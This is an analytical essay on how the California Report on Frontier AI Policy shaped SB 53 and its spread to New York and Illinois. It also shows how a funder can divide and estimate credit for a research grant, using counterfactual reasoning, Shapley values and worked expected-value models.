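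In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers to write safety plans before training a model, be able to shut it down, and put safeguards in place, subject to outside audits, before releasing it. The bill would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee developers.

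Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could prove just as dangerous, and he wanted a law based on evidence about where AI was heading. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so his stated objection was probably not the whole reason for the veto. Better evidence may not be what changed his mind, because SB 53 requires much less of companies.

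In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for a report on how the state should govern AI. They sent a draft to reviewers in March 2025, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the final version on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and backed no particular bill. They called their approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies should publish how they handle risks and others should be able to check.

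SB 53 was already before the California Legislature by then. An early version stated only the Legislature's intent to pass safeguards, which might include the expert group's findings, though the group had not yet published any. After the final report came out, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, changed SB 53 to "more closely align" with it (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*).

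Not all of the changes became law. The table compares Bommasani and colleagues' recommendations with the bill as the Assembly committee proposed to amend it in July, and with the law Newsom signed in September.

| Recommendation | Bill in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish how they manage risks | Yes | Yes |
| Companies report serious incidents | Yes | Yes, but fewer kinds of incident |
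| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on safety risks |
| Outside assessment of risks | Yearly audits from 2030 | Companies only describe how they use outside assessors |
| Thresholds that can change with the technology | The attorney general could change who counts as a large developer | Officials suggest changes and the legislature decides |
| Companies disclose how they get training data | No | No |

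SB 53 also lacks the "safe harbor" that Bommasani and colleagues suggested, which would protect outsiders who test models from legal trouble.

The audits are the best evidence of the report's influence, which was enough to get them into the bill but not to keep them there against industry opposition. In July the committee added them specifically to carry out a recommendation in the report. By 11 September, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill again, legislators had removed them "to address opposition concerns". They had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted more companies from the main duties.

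Public statements are plentiful but weaker evidence. In the text of SB 53, the California Legislature found that the expert group had recommended "sound principles". The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said the bill enacted the group's recommendations, and the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) said much the same. But Wiener needed Newsom's signature, so he had a strong reason to credit Newsom's own experts. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the three experts say only that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

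California might well have passed some frontier AI law without the report. Wiener was going to try again, and Newsom was probably already leaning towards regulating the industry when he commissioned a report on how to do it. The report probably had more effect on what SB 53 requires than on whether California passed a law. Credit for the report also differs from credit for its authors, because Newsom could have asked other academics, who would probably have recommended disclosure too.

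### Did the report reach New York and Illinois?

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act five days before the final report came out. Bommasani and colleagues mention bills in New York and Illinois that would require developers to publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits. Lawmakers in both states thus had the idea of regulating frontier developers without the final report. The early Illinois bill also slightly weakens the case that SB 53 caused the Illinois law of 2026.

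The final report deserves little credit for the audits in that law, even if they look like a recommendation that failed in California and succeeded in Illinois. Illinois legislators were considering audits before the report appeared.

The California report most clearly reached New York and Illinois through the text of SB 53, which both states copied. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also describes SB 53 as having "inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois". Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, so he had little reason to play down the report's influence. It is unclear whether legislators in either state also used the report directly. A citation in a sponsor's memo or a committee hearing would be good evidence that they did. Without one, an analyst should credit the report only with what it changed in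 those states through SB 53.

### Everyone else who worked on SB 53

Wiener wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. More than 20 groups working on technology and youth safety wrote to Newsom in support, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

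Companies also contributed. Anthropic backed the bill before it passed, which made it harder for opponents to argue that no developer could accept it. Lima-Strong reports that Meta and OpenAI welcomed the law but had not openly championed it. The leading developers' voluntary safety frameworks gave legislators working examples of what to require. Trade groups that opposed the bill influenced it too, since legislators dropped the audits to satisfy opponents.

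Giving the California report all the credit for SB 53 would leave none for other contributors. The report drew on earlier research, and more than 20 outsiders reviewed its draft. The Assembly committee also quoted the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on the danger of waiting for stronger evidence.

### Experiments on whether research changes policy

One law can't show how often research changes policy, because no one can observe what California would have done if Newsom had never asked for a report. The best causal evidence comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with an association of Brazilian municipalities at its convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters for taxpayers. Several trials had shown that such letters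 lead more people to pay on time. The other 937 received no invitation to the session.

Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities, reached at least one official in 81% of them, and asked whether the municipality sent reminders.

Mayors who choose to attend a talk on tax research may already be keener on such policies, so Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then attributed the difference to the mayors who had attended. Attending raised the chance that a municipality used reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect is about 4 points, so inviting 100 mayors led to about four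 more municipalities using them.

Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that the mayors were responding to the idea of reminder letters rather than the evidence for them. A plain recommendation from the same trusted association might have worked as well. In a separate experiment with 764 officials, most participants changed their beliefs after learning the results of a study on early childhood programmes, but about a quarter didn't.

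The American results are less encouraging about the use of evidence. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments apply behavioural science. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. The cities had helped design the trials and had tested the messages on their own residents, but they kept using the new version in only 27% of cases.

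Whether a change had worked made surprisingly little difference to whether cities adopted it. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had produced a statistically significant improvement, and 25% of those that had apparently made things worse. They adopted changes with larger effects somewhat more often, but that difference could have been chance.

Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the message. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they already sent the message, but in only 6 of 52 cases (12%) when the message was new. Researchers and staff who forecast the results had expected a gap of only 11 percentage points. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia, because changing the wording of a letter is easy but setting up a new mailing needs staff and a manager who cares. This evidence is less secure than the Brazilian result because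 nobody randomly assigned cities to old or new messages, though the gap remained when they compared trials within the same city.

SB 53 fits this pattern fairly well. Wiener already had a bill, a coalition and a legislature that had voted for something stronger, so the report only had to change the bill's text. A report on a kind of regulation that no legislator had taken up would have had to start the process, which is harder. This suggests that funders should favour research on questions that an existing bill has to settle, although a pattern found in letters about parking fines may not hold for bills.

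### How far AI legislation differs

Reminder letters are cheap and nobody campaigns against them. A Brazilian mayor could adopt them without anyone's approval, whereas SB 53 needed the approval of both houses of the legislature and the governor, despite opposition from several trade groups. The mayors also heard about effects measured in several trials. No one has run a trial of an AI safety law, and Bommasani and colleagues relied on simulations and case studies of subjects such as the early internet and energy policy.

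These differences suggest that a briefing on AI regulation would change fewer decisions than the session in Brazil did. If a think tank briefs legislators who haven't asked for its advice, 10 points probably overstates the effect. But Newsom asked for the California report, while the mayors hadn't asked for anything. A report a governor commissioned, on a bill that is waiting for it, could easily matter more than a 45-minute talk.

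The outcome also differs, because Hjort and colleagues measured only whether a municipality used a policy. The California report may have changed several clauses of a law that would have passed anyway, and a study of yes-or-no decisions can't measure the value of those changes.

### Counterfactual credit and Shapley values

Suppose an analyst has determined that a law is worth 55.75 units of risk reduction and now wants to divide the credit among a researcher, an advocate and a sponsor in the legislature. All three were necessary for the law to pass.

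Counterfactual credit is the value of the world with a contributor minus its value without that contributor, so it measures what a grant changed. Each of the three can truthfully say that the whole 55.75 units depended on them, but their claims add up to 167.25. A foundation that paid all three and added up the credit claimed in their annual reports would overstate its achievement by a factor of three.

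The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperation, avoids this. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. Three people can join in six orders. Whoever joins last adds the whole 55.75 units, because nothing happens until all three are there. The researcher is last in two of the six orders and so receives 2/6 × 55.75, or 18.58 units. The other two receive the same, so the shares add up to 55.75, apart from rounding.

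Counterfactual claims can also add up to too little credit, as in the earlier example of the four sources of safety frameworks. The Shapley value corrects this too. *Shapley values*, an essay by Nuño Sempere, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz. Each would have invented calculus without the other, so each gets zero counterfactual credit, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

Shapley values are hard to estimate because they require numbers for combinations that nobody observed. The example above assumed that the advocate and the sponsor would have achieved nothing without the researcher. That seems wrong for California, where Wiener and the advocates had already got a bill through the legislature before the report existed. Suppose instead that the advocate and the sponsor could have passed a weaker law worth 30 units by themselves, and that every other incomplete group would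 still have achieved nothing.

| | Counterfactual, all three needed | Shapley, all three needed | Counterfactual, weaker law possible without research | Shapley, weaker law possible without research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 55.75 | 18.58 | 25.75 | 8.58 |
| Advocate | 55.75 | 18.58 | 55.75 | 23.58 |
| Sponsor | 55.75 | 18.58 | 55.75 | 23.58 |
| Total | 167.25 | 55.75 | 137.25 | 55.75 |

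The researcher's share falls by more than half because of a guess about a law that never passed. Counterfactual credit also depends on guesses, but calculating the researcher's credit takes only one, the value of what the others would have done without the researcher. Shapley values require a figure for every possible group of contributors. Ten contributors, which isn't many for SB 53, can be combined in 1,024 ways, and we can observe the result of only one.

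Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, reach a similar conclusion about charities whose benefits come all at once or not at all, such as those that try to change a political institution. They think the Shapley value is the right tool in principle but requires far more information than evaluators of aid and development ever have.

Shares also depend on how an analyst groups the contributors. SB 53, for example, had three sponsoring groups. If the advocate in the first example is counted as three groups, all of them necessary, there are five contributors and the researcher's share drops from 18.58 to 11.15, even though the research is the same. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to be vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000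 if it counts as ten agencies.

### Deciding on one grant

A funder deciding whether to make a single grant should still use the counterfactual. Suppose the researcher needs a grant that would achieve 25 units elsewhere. The advocate and the sponsor have already committed themselves, and their work will be wasted without the research. Funding the research gains 55.75 units and gives up 25. A funder who compared the research's Shapley share of 18.58 with those 25 units would turn the researcher down, and the total would be 30.75 units lower.

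Sempere responds with the good point that people who each maximise their own counterfactual credit can make a bad choice together. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, which needs both of them, or each fund a separate project worth 10. Each would claim 15 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both choose the joint project and the total is 15 instead of 20. Their Shapley values would be 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to fund the separate projects.

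But this works only while both decisions are open. If Bob has already paid for half of the joint project and can't get his money back, Alice does more good by completing it, for a gain of 15, than by funding something worth 10. If Bob hasn't decided, they can compare the totals of 20 and 15 directly, without using Shapley values.

In the example of the law, the mistake comes from ignoring what the other contributors would otherwise have done with their time. Suppose the advocate and the sponsor could each achieve 25 units elsewhere if the research didn't go ahead.

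| Without the research grant... | Gain from the grant | Gain after its cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| The others' work is wasted | 55.75 | 30.75 |
| The advocate does other work worth 25 | 30.75 | 5.75 |
| The advocate and the sponsor each do other work worth 25 | 5.75 | −19.25 |

The last row gives the same answer as treating the three efforts as one project, which costs 75 units and returns 55.75. A foundation considering funding all three should value them together. If it approved each grant separately because the return of 55.75 exceeds the grant's cost of 25, it would lose 19.25 units overall, even though all three grantees would report success.

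Shapley values are more useful for judging past work. A foundation might want to compare the records of ten grantees or divide a prize among them. Because the shares add up to the total, the grantees can't all claim full credit for the same law. The foundation should treat the shares as rough estimates, and settle the list of contributors before anyone knows who would gain from splitting a group in two.

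### Grants along a chain of laws

Research can also get credit for the same benefit at several points in a chain. Suppose SB 53 alone is worth 10 units, adding New York's law brings the total to 12, and adding Illinois's law with its audits brings it to 15. Suppose also, for simplicity, that none of the three laws would have passed without a certain piece of research.

The research is then worth 15 units, the difference it made to the whole set of laws. That total already includes the New York and Illinois laws, so an analyst shouldn't add more when a New York legislator later cites the research, or multiply the 15 units by a diffusion multiplier for California.

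A grant for the New York campaign needs a different comparison. New York's law might be worth 10 units if it were the only one in the country, since it requires much the same as California's. But if the foundation makes the grant after California has acted, the campaign can add only 2 units. Similarly, a later grant for the Illinois campaign can add 3, although the Illinois law alone might be worth 13.

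| Grant | Value of the law if it were the only one | Value of the grant when the foundation makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Research behind SB 53 | 10 | 15 |
| New York campaign | 10 | 2 |
| Illinois campaign | 13 | 3 |

The last column adds up to 20, but the three laws together are worth only 15. The column counts 5 units twice, because the value of the research already includes what the later campaigns helped to secure. Each figure can be right for its own decision, but in its annual report the foundation should give 15 for the whole chain. When it first decides whether to fund the research, it should also subtract whatever the later campaigns' money and staff would have achieved elsewhere.

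The value of the New York grant also depends on its date. In early 2025 nobody knew whether California would pass a law. If the chance was 50%, a campaign certain to succeed in New York was worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 units. By October California had acted, and the campaign was worth 2. A foundation that made the grant in early 2025 should judge its decision by the 6 units expected at the time and the grant's results by the 2.

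The credit for research also includes its share of any harm along the chain. In the earlier example of New York's stronger bill, SB 53's total effect was 12 units if the governor would never have signed that bill, but only 4.5 if there was an even chance that she would. Suppose the California report raised SB 53's chance of passing by 20 percentage points and changed nothing else. The report is then worth 2.4 units in the first case and 0.9 in the second, even though its authors had no part in what happened in New York.

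## A worked estimate for a research grant

In the earlier example, a researcher, an advocate and a sponsor shared the credit for a law worth 55.75 units. That figure comes from a model of California, New York and Illinois that is simple enough to work through by hand. The closest published estimates are less explicit about spread, and some leave it out.

### How published estimates treat spread

Josephson makes the boldest claim, calling the California effect a "force-multiplier" that delivers federal-level impact for something closer to state-level effort. Josephson doesn't quantify this, but the odds given for different kinds of rule allow a rough estimate. California has about 12% of the US population. A rule with an 80% chance of a California effect, such as one on training data or one that sorts AI uses by risk, would on average cover 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 12%, or 82% of the country. A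 rule with a 20% chance would cover about 30%. These figures reflect only what companies do, not whether New York will pass a similar law. Josephson also warns in a footnote that the effect could spread harmful regulation.

Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, went all the way from dollars to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York, was running for Congress. Neyman estimated how much his election would reduce the risk:

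5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

The 5% is the difference in existential risk between generally wise and generally unwise US government decisions on AI. Congress accounts for 10% of that difference, and Bores would make Congress 2% better. The final factor of 2 allows for his influence outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary. Neyman also estimated that donating $85,000 on the campaign's first day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. That donation would therefore reduce existential risk by about 1 in 500,000.

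Neyman expected a win to encourage other legislators to sponsor similar bills despite opposition from technology companies. This is a form of diffusion, but the formula has no separate input for it. The 2% may already include it, or Neyman may have left it out, so a reader who adds it could be counting it twice.

In an independent check, someone rebuilt the election half of the estimate with ranges instead of single figures. This gave a 50% range of $36,000 to $380,000 for the cost of one percentage point, much wider than Neyman's, mainly because the cost of winning one more vote is so uncertain. The check didn't test the 1 in 5,000, which is the less certain half of the estimate.

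Charities that campaign for regulation in other fields have the same problem. In late 2020 the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) tested paint on sale in Malawi and found high levels of lead. It showed the results to the national standards bureau, which agreed to start enforcing its existing rules. LEEP (2021) assumed that this brought enforcement forward by eight years, which it called "a guess". That is more than the five years organisations usually assume, and far less than the about 40 years that close referendums suggest.

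On that assumption, the programme costs $14 for each year of healthy life it saves, with gains in income converted to equivalent years. The cost would be $21 if LEEP had brought enforcement forward by four years instead of eight, and $12 if by twelve. Halving the period doesn't double the cost, partly because LEEP counts the government's enforcement costs only for that period. The share of lead exposure that comes from paint matters more. LEEP assumed 20%, and at 5% the cost would rise to $48.

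The Malawi model leaves out any effect on other countries. In 2024 LEEP published a model of its programmes in 13 countries, which put the cost at $4.49, with a 90% range from $0.78 to $12.93. This model includes LEEP's spending on advocacy for a global response to lead poisoning, but not the results of that advocacy. If the advocacy works at all, the programmes are more cost-effective than the model estimates. If one of the 13 countries acted partly because another had, the total may include the benefit, but the model doesn't list it separately.

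Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to lead paint in low- and middle-income countries* estimates, with 90% confidence, that introducing bans twice as fast across all these countries would protect 31 to 101 million children from lead paint. The assumed doubling in speed includes any effect of countries copying each other's bans, without estimating it separately. That is fine for judging the size of the opportunity, but a funder would still need to know how much one grant could speed up the bans.

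| Estimate | Spread to other governments | Bring-forward |
|---|---|---|
| Josephson | A reason to work in California, but without a number | Not estimated |
| Neyman | A listed benefit with no input of its own | Not estimated |
| LEEP, Malawi | Left out | Eight years, a guess |
| LEEP, 13 countries | Cost of global advocacy included, its benefit left out | Compared with no programme in each country |
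| Rethink Priorities | Hidden in the speed of bans | Bans arrive twice as fast |

### The value of California's law

An estimate of the value of California's law can include separate inputs for the law's spread. All the numbers here are illustrative, and the probabilities are ones an analyst might have chosen in 2025, before California acted. Over the period of the estimate, the first frontier law in force reduces risk by 100 units, whichever state passes it. Each further law adds only 5 units, because it binds the same companies. If Illinois passes a law, its audits add another 25.

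| | Chance if California has a law | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| New York passes a law | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Illinois passes a law with audits | 0.3 | 0.1 |

New York and Illinois decide independently of each other. With California's law in force, the expected value is:

100 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × (5 + 25) = 113.5

Without California's law, either of the other states might have the first law, so the calculation has to go through each combination.

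| Laws passed without California's | Chance | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| New York's only | 0.45 | 100 | 45.00 |
| Illinois's only | 0.05 | 125 | 6.25 |
| Both | 0.05 | 130 | 6.50 |
| Expected value | | | 57.75 |

The total effect of California's law is 113.5 − 57.75 = 55.75 units.

The own effect is the value California's law adds if the other states' chances stay at 0.5 and 0.1. The expected value with the law is then 100 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 105.5, so the own effect is 105.5 − 57.75 = 47.75. The remaining 8 units are the diffusion effect. Six of them come from Illinois, because a law with audits adds much more than a near copy. The multiplier is 55.75 ÷ 47.75, or about 1.17.

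Counting three laws at 100 units each would give 300, more than five times the right answer. Most of the difference comes from overlap, because all three laws together are worth only 135. Allowing for the chance that New York or Illinois doesn't act lowers the total to 113.5, and subtracting the value of what would have happened if California hadn't acted lowers it to 55.75.

The model assumes that New York would pass much the same law with or without California. Suppose instead that in half the cases where New York would have acted alone, it would have enacted the stronger bill its legislature passed in June 2025. In proportion to the earlier example, that bill is worth 150 units by itself and 160 alongside California's law. The total effect of California's law then falls to 43.25 and the multiplier to 0.88. The model also leaves out Congress, where the net effect in the earlier example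 was close to zero.

### From the law to the research

If a piece of research raised the chance that California would pass its law by 10 percentage points, the research gets credit for 0.1 × 55.75, or about 5.6 units. An analyst who started from 300 would give it 30. The 5.6 units already include the research's influence on New York and Illinois through California's law.

Research can also influence New York directly, for example if a sponsor there uses it to persuade colleagues. Suppose it raises California's chance of passing the law from 60% to 70% and adds 5 percentage points to New York's chance whether or not California passes it.

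| | California has a law | California has no law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with the research | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Value of 5 more points in New York | 0.25 | 4.53 |
| Contribution | 0.18 | 1.36 |

The direct route adds about 1.5 units, which brings the research's credit to 7.1. Nearly all of those 1.5 units come from cases where California fails to pass a law, because New York's might then be the only one.

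An easy mistake is to value the 5 points in New York at 100 units each way, which adds 5 units instead of 1.5.

Research that reached Illinois instead would do more good because of the audits. Five extra points there would add 2.2 units, even though Illinois is less likely to act.

### Converting units to existential risk

To compare AI policy with other work, a funder needs to convert units into something more meaningful. One way is to start from Neyman's 5% and estimate what share of it a disclosure law could secure. If the first law in force secures 0.2% of it, that law reduces existential risk by 1 in 10,000. The share could easily be ten times smaller or larger, so a reasonable range for the reduction is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The table assumes that the research cost $500,000 and earned 5.6 units of credit.

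| Risk reduction from the first law | Risk reduction from the research | Cost of reducing risk by 0.01 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.8 million | $90 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 180,000 | $9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 18,000 | $0.9 million |

Neyman's first-day figures imply that the Bores campaign would achieve the same reduction for about $4.3 million. On the middle row, the research is about half as cost-effective as that. If the analyst had credited the research with 30 units, the same reduction would have cost $1.7 million, and the research would have looked more than twice as cost-effective as the campaign. So how an analyst counts laws can change which grant a funder chooses. But the table covers a hundredfold range, and even a correct comparison is of little use unless the same person chose the risk figures for both grants.

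### Running the estimate as a simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation replaces each single figure with a range of possible values. A computer draws one value for every input, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. For California's law, each run would have four steps:

1. Draw the political climate, meaning how much the public and legislators want an AI law.
2. Draw each state's chances, and the effect of the research, from distributions that depend on that climate.
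3. Draw the value of a further law, the value of audits and the conversion to existential risk.
4. Calculate the expected value without California's law, with it but no reaction from other states, and with their reactions, using the same draws each time.

A beta distribution suits a state's chance of passing a law, since it never goes below 0 or above 1. A lognormal distribution suits the risk conversion, because that figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The distribution for the research's effect probably needs a lump of probability at zero. If there is a 60% chance that the research changed nothing and a 40% chance that it added 25 points, the average is still 10 points, but the grant most likely achieved nothing.

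Simulation can change the central estimate as well as add a range around it. LEEP's Malawi model gave $11 with a single figure for each input. When LEEP used distributions instead, the median was $14 and the mean $18, with a 90% range from $6 to $47. The gap between median and mean would be larger here. If the 90% range for the first law runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the distribution is lognormal, the median is 1 in 10,000 but the mean is 2.7 times as high. A funder who wants to maximise expected value should use the mean, though it depends heavily on the most optimistic draws.

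#### Inputs that move together

The simulation should include the political climate because it affects several inputs at once. Suppose New York's chance of acting without California is 20% in an indifferent climate and 80% in a keen one, and the two climates are equally likely. California's law is then worth 82.9 units in the indifferent climate and 28.6 in the keen one, so its average value is still 55.75 units.

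If the research adds 15 points to California's chance in the indifferent climate and 5 in the keen one, its average credit is 6.9 units. If the two effects are swapped, the average credit is 4.2 units. The research adds 10 points on average in both cases, but the credits differ by 2.7 units, more than three times what diffusion contributes to the credit.

New York and Illinois may not decide independently either. If Illinois would act without California only when New York also does, the chance that at least one of them acts falls from 55% to 50%, and California's law is worth 60.5 units instead of 55.75. Treating the chances as timing also gives 60.5. Over a ten-year period with no law in California, a 50% chance would mean that New York's law takes effect halfway through, and a 10% chance would mean that Illinois's law is in force for only the last year.

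It is better to average the total effects and the own effects separately, then divide, than to average the multipliers. The multiplier is 1.13 in the indifferent climate and 1.29 in the keen one, where the own effect is much smaller. These average 1.21, but the average total effect divided by the average own effect is 1.17. Runs with an own effect near zero would distort the average multiplier much more.

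#### The inputs that matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where more research would be worthwhile. The starting point is the credit of 5.6 units.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Credit for the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the research on California's chance | 10 points | 3 to 30 | 1.7 to 16.7 |
| New York's chance without California | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 8.3 to 2.9 |
| Value of each further law | 5 | 0 to 20 | 5.0 to 7.3 |
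| Illinois's chance without California | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 6.2 to 4.0 |
| Value of Illinois's audits | 25 | 0 to 75 | 5.1 to 6.6 |
| Illinois's chance with California | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 5.0 to 6.5 |
| New York's chance with California | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 | 5.4 to 5.6 |

The estimate depends heavily on what New York would have done without California, mostly because that determines how much California's own law adds. Whether New York follows California hardly matters, so an analyst with a week to work on the estimate would do better to interview New York legislators about their plans before SB 53 than to track which states have copied it.

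The conversion to existential risk is more uncertain than anything in the table. The research's credit is the product of four factors. If all four are lognormal and independent, each one's share of the uncertainty is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the ratio between the top and bottom of its range.

| Input | 90% range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction from 100 units | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 75% |
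| Effect of the research on California's chance | 3 to 30 points | 19% |
| Own effect of California's law | 22 to 73 units | 5% |
| Multiplier | 0.9 to 1.5 | 1% |

A funder comparing two pieces of research on frontier AI laws can use the same risk conversion for both, which cancels out the uncertainty in that conversion. The multiplier then accounts for about 4% of the remaining uncertainty.

### When a large multiplier is justified

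The multiplier is small in this example because the three laws bind the same companies. It would be larger if each state regulated different companies, as with a rule for local landlords or employers, and each law were worth 100 units regardless of the others. With the same chances and no audits, the own effect of California's law would be 100 and the diffusion effect would be 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 60, so the multiplier would be 1.6. The research would get credit for 16 units.

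Even then, the multiplier is well below 3. To reach 3, California's law would have to, for example, raise the chance of a law in each of ten equally important states by 20 percentage points. That is a lot of influence, but it is possible if the law exposes a scandal, as California's breach notification law helped to do with ChoicePoint.

Lead paint rules resemble this second example more than frontier AI laws do. LEEP found four local manufacturers and two imported brands in Malawi. A ban in another country would mostly regulate other manufacturers and protect other children. Leaving out spread probably causes a larger underestimate in LEEP's models than it would in an estimate for SB 53.

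A multiplier can also be large because the law does little by itself, as with breach notification. Suppose a small state passes a law worth only 2 units because it barely changes developers' behaviour, but Congress uses it as a model. If this raises the chance of a federal law worth 100 units by 5 percentage points, the total effect is 2 + 5 = 7 units. The multiplier is 3.5, but a funder needs to know the total effect.

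### Estimates before and after the laws pass

The calculation so far uses only what an analyst could have known before any state acted. The analyst can update the estimate once California has a law and other states have made their choices. This update assumes that any state that would have passed a law without California's would also have passed one with it. If New York passed a law after California did, there is a 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 56%, chance that it would have passed one without California's. For Illinois, the chance is 33%.

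| States that followed California | Chance, given California's law | Value of the laws in force | Expected value without California's law | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27% | 135 | 79.6 | 55.4 |
| New York only | 63% | 105 | 55.6 | 49.4 |
| Illinois only | 3% | 130 | 41.7 | 88.3 |
| Neither | 7% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is again 55.75. California's law is worth most if no other state follows with its own, because then it is the only law and no other state would have acted in California's place. Spread improves safety here, but it also suggests that other states were willing to act anyway.

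In reality, both New York and Illinois followed California. That leaves the total effect of California's law almost unchanged at 55.4 units, but raises its multiplier from 1.17 to 1.67. The own effect falls to 33.1, because a law in either state now looks more likely without California, and the diffusion effect rises to 22.2. Combining the later multiplier with the earlier own effect would overstate the total effect at about 80 units.

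The research's credit also changes once the law passes. If the research raised California's chance of passing the law from 60% to 70%, there is a one-in-seven chance that the law passed because of the research. The credit is then 55.4 ÷ 7, or 7.9 units, up from 5.6 before the law passed. If the law had failed, the credit would have been zero. A foundation that looks back only at grants connected to successful laws will therefore overestimate what such grants are worth when it makes them.

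The Bores estimate went through a similar process. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes AI regulation, named Bores as its main target in November 2025 and spent about $2.5 million on advertisements against him. In the spring, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (Neyman, 2026) raised the estimate of his chance of winning from 20% to 30%, partly because the attacks had brought him favourable coverage. But the estimated cost of adding one percentage point had risen from $85,000 to nearly $350,000, because donations no longer had the advantage of being early and each extra dollar had less effect in a race with so much money.

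Neyman also gave more weight to spread. Friends working on AI policy in Washington had told Neyman that advisers were warning members of Congress away from AI safety for fear of similar attacks. A win for Bores would have made the group look much less threatening. This effect still had no number, and whether it is positive or negative depends on the decision being valued. Suppose a win would have encouraged other legislators by 10 units and a loss would have discouraged them by 5. With a 30% chance of winning, the decision to run has an expected effect of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 units. A donation that adds one percentage point to the chance of winning is still worth 0.01 × (10 + 5) = 0.15 units, because it makes a loss less likely.

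Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, by 35,822 votes to 40,106 with 87% of ballots counted (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Neyman had estimated that $3,500 would win about five more votes, so no ordinary donor could have changed the result. The loss doesn't show that the donations were a mistake or that 30% was the wrong forecast. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups opposed to AI regulation struggled to turn their spending into victories that November, so the loss may have frightened legislators less than Neyman feared.

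### Whether to include spread at all

There is a reasonable case for leaving spread out of estimates for frontier AI laws. Spread adds 8 units to the law's own effect of 47.75, while other inputs can double or halve the answer. Its effect may even be negative, if California's law weakened New York's. Anyone applying for a grant can name a state that might copy their bill, and a funder can't easily check that claim. Leaving spread out also makes an estimate easier to compare with others that omit it, such as LEEP's.

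The best argument against leaving out spread is that the error doesn't average out over many grants. Where spread is helpful, the error always undervalues the first law, so a funder who ignores spread will tend to spend too little on first laws and too much on copies. The estimate also leaves out the harm done when a bad law spreads, which was Josephson's worry.

A funder might have to choose between research for California's law and research for an unrelated law worth 50 units that no other state would copy. Here, the research costs the same for each law and raises each law's chance of passing by the same amount. A funder who leaves out spread values California's law at 47.75 units and chooses the other law, a loss of 5.75 units if the law passes. A funder who counts three laws at 100 units each would choose California's even over a law worth 200, a loss of 144.25. Ignoring spread is therefore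 a much smaller mistake than counting adopters when the laws bind the same companies. When they bind different companies, ignoring spread could lose more than a third of the value, as in the example with a multiplier of 1.6.

An analyst who has time to estimate other states' choices can avoid both mistakes by listing the diffusion effect on a separate line. For this grant, California's law contributes 4.8 units through its own effect and 0.8 through its diffusion effect. The diffusion figure could be as low as −0.6 if New York might have passed its stronger bill, or as high as 1.7 if California's law made Illinois 60% likely to act. A funder who distrusts that figure can ignore it and still use the rest of the estimate.
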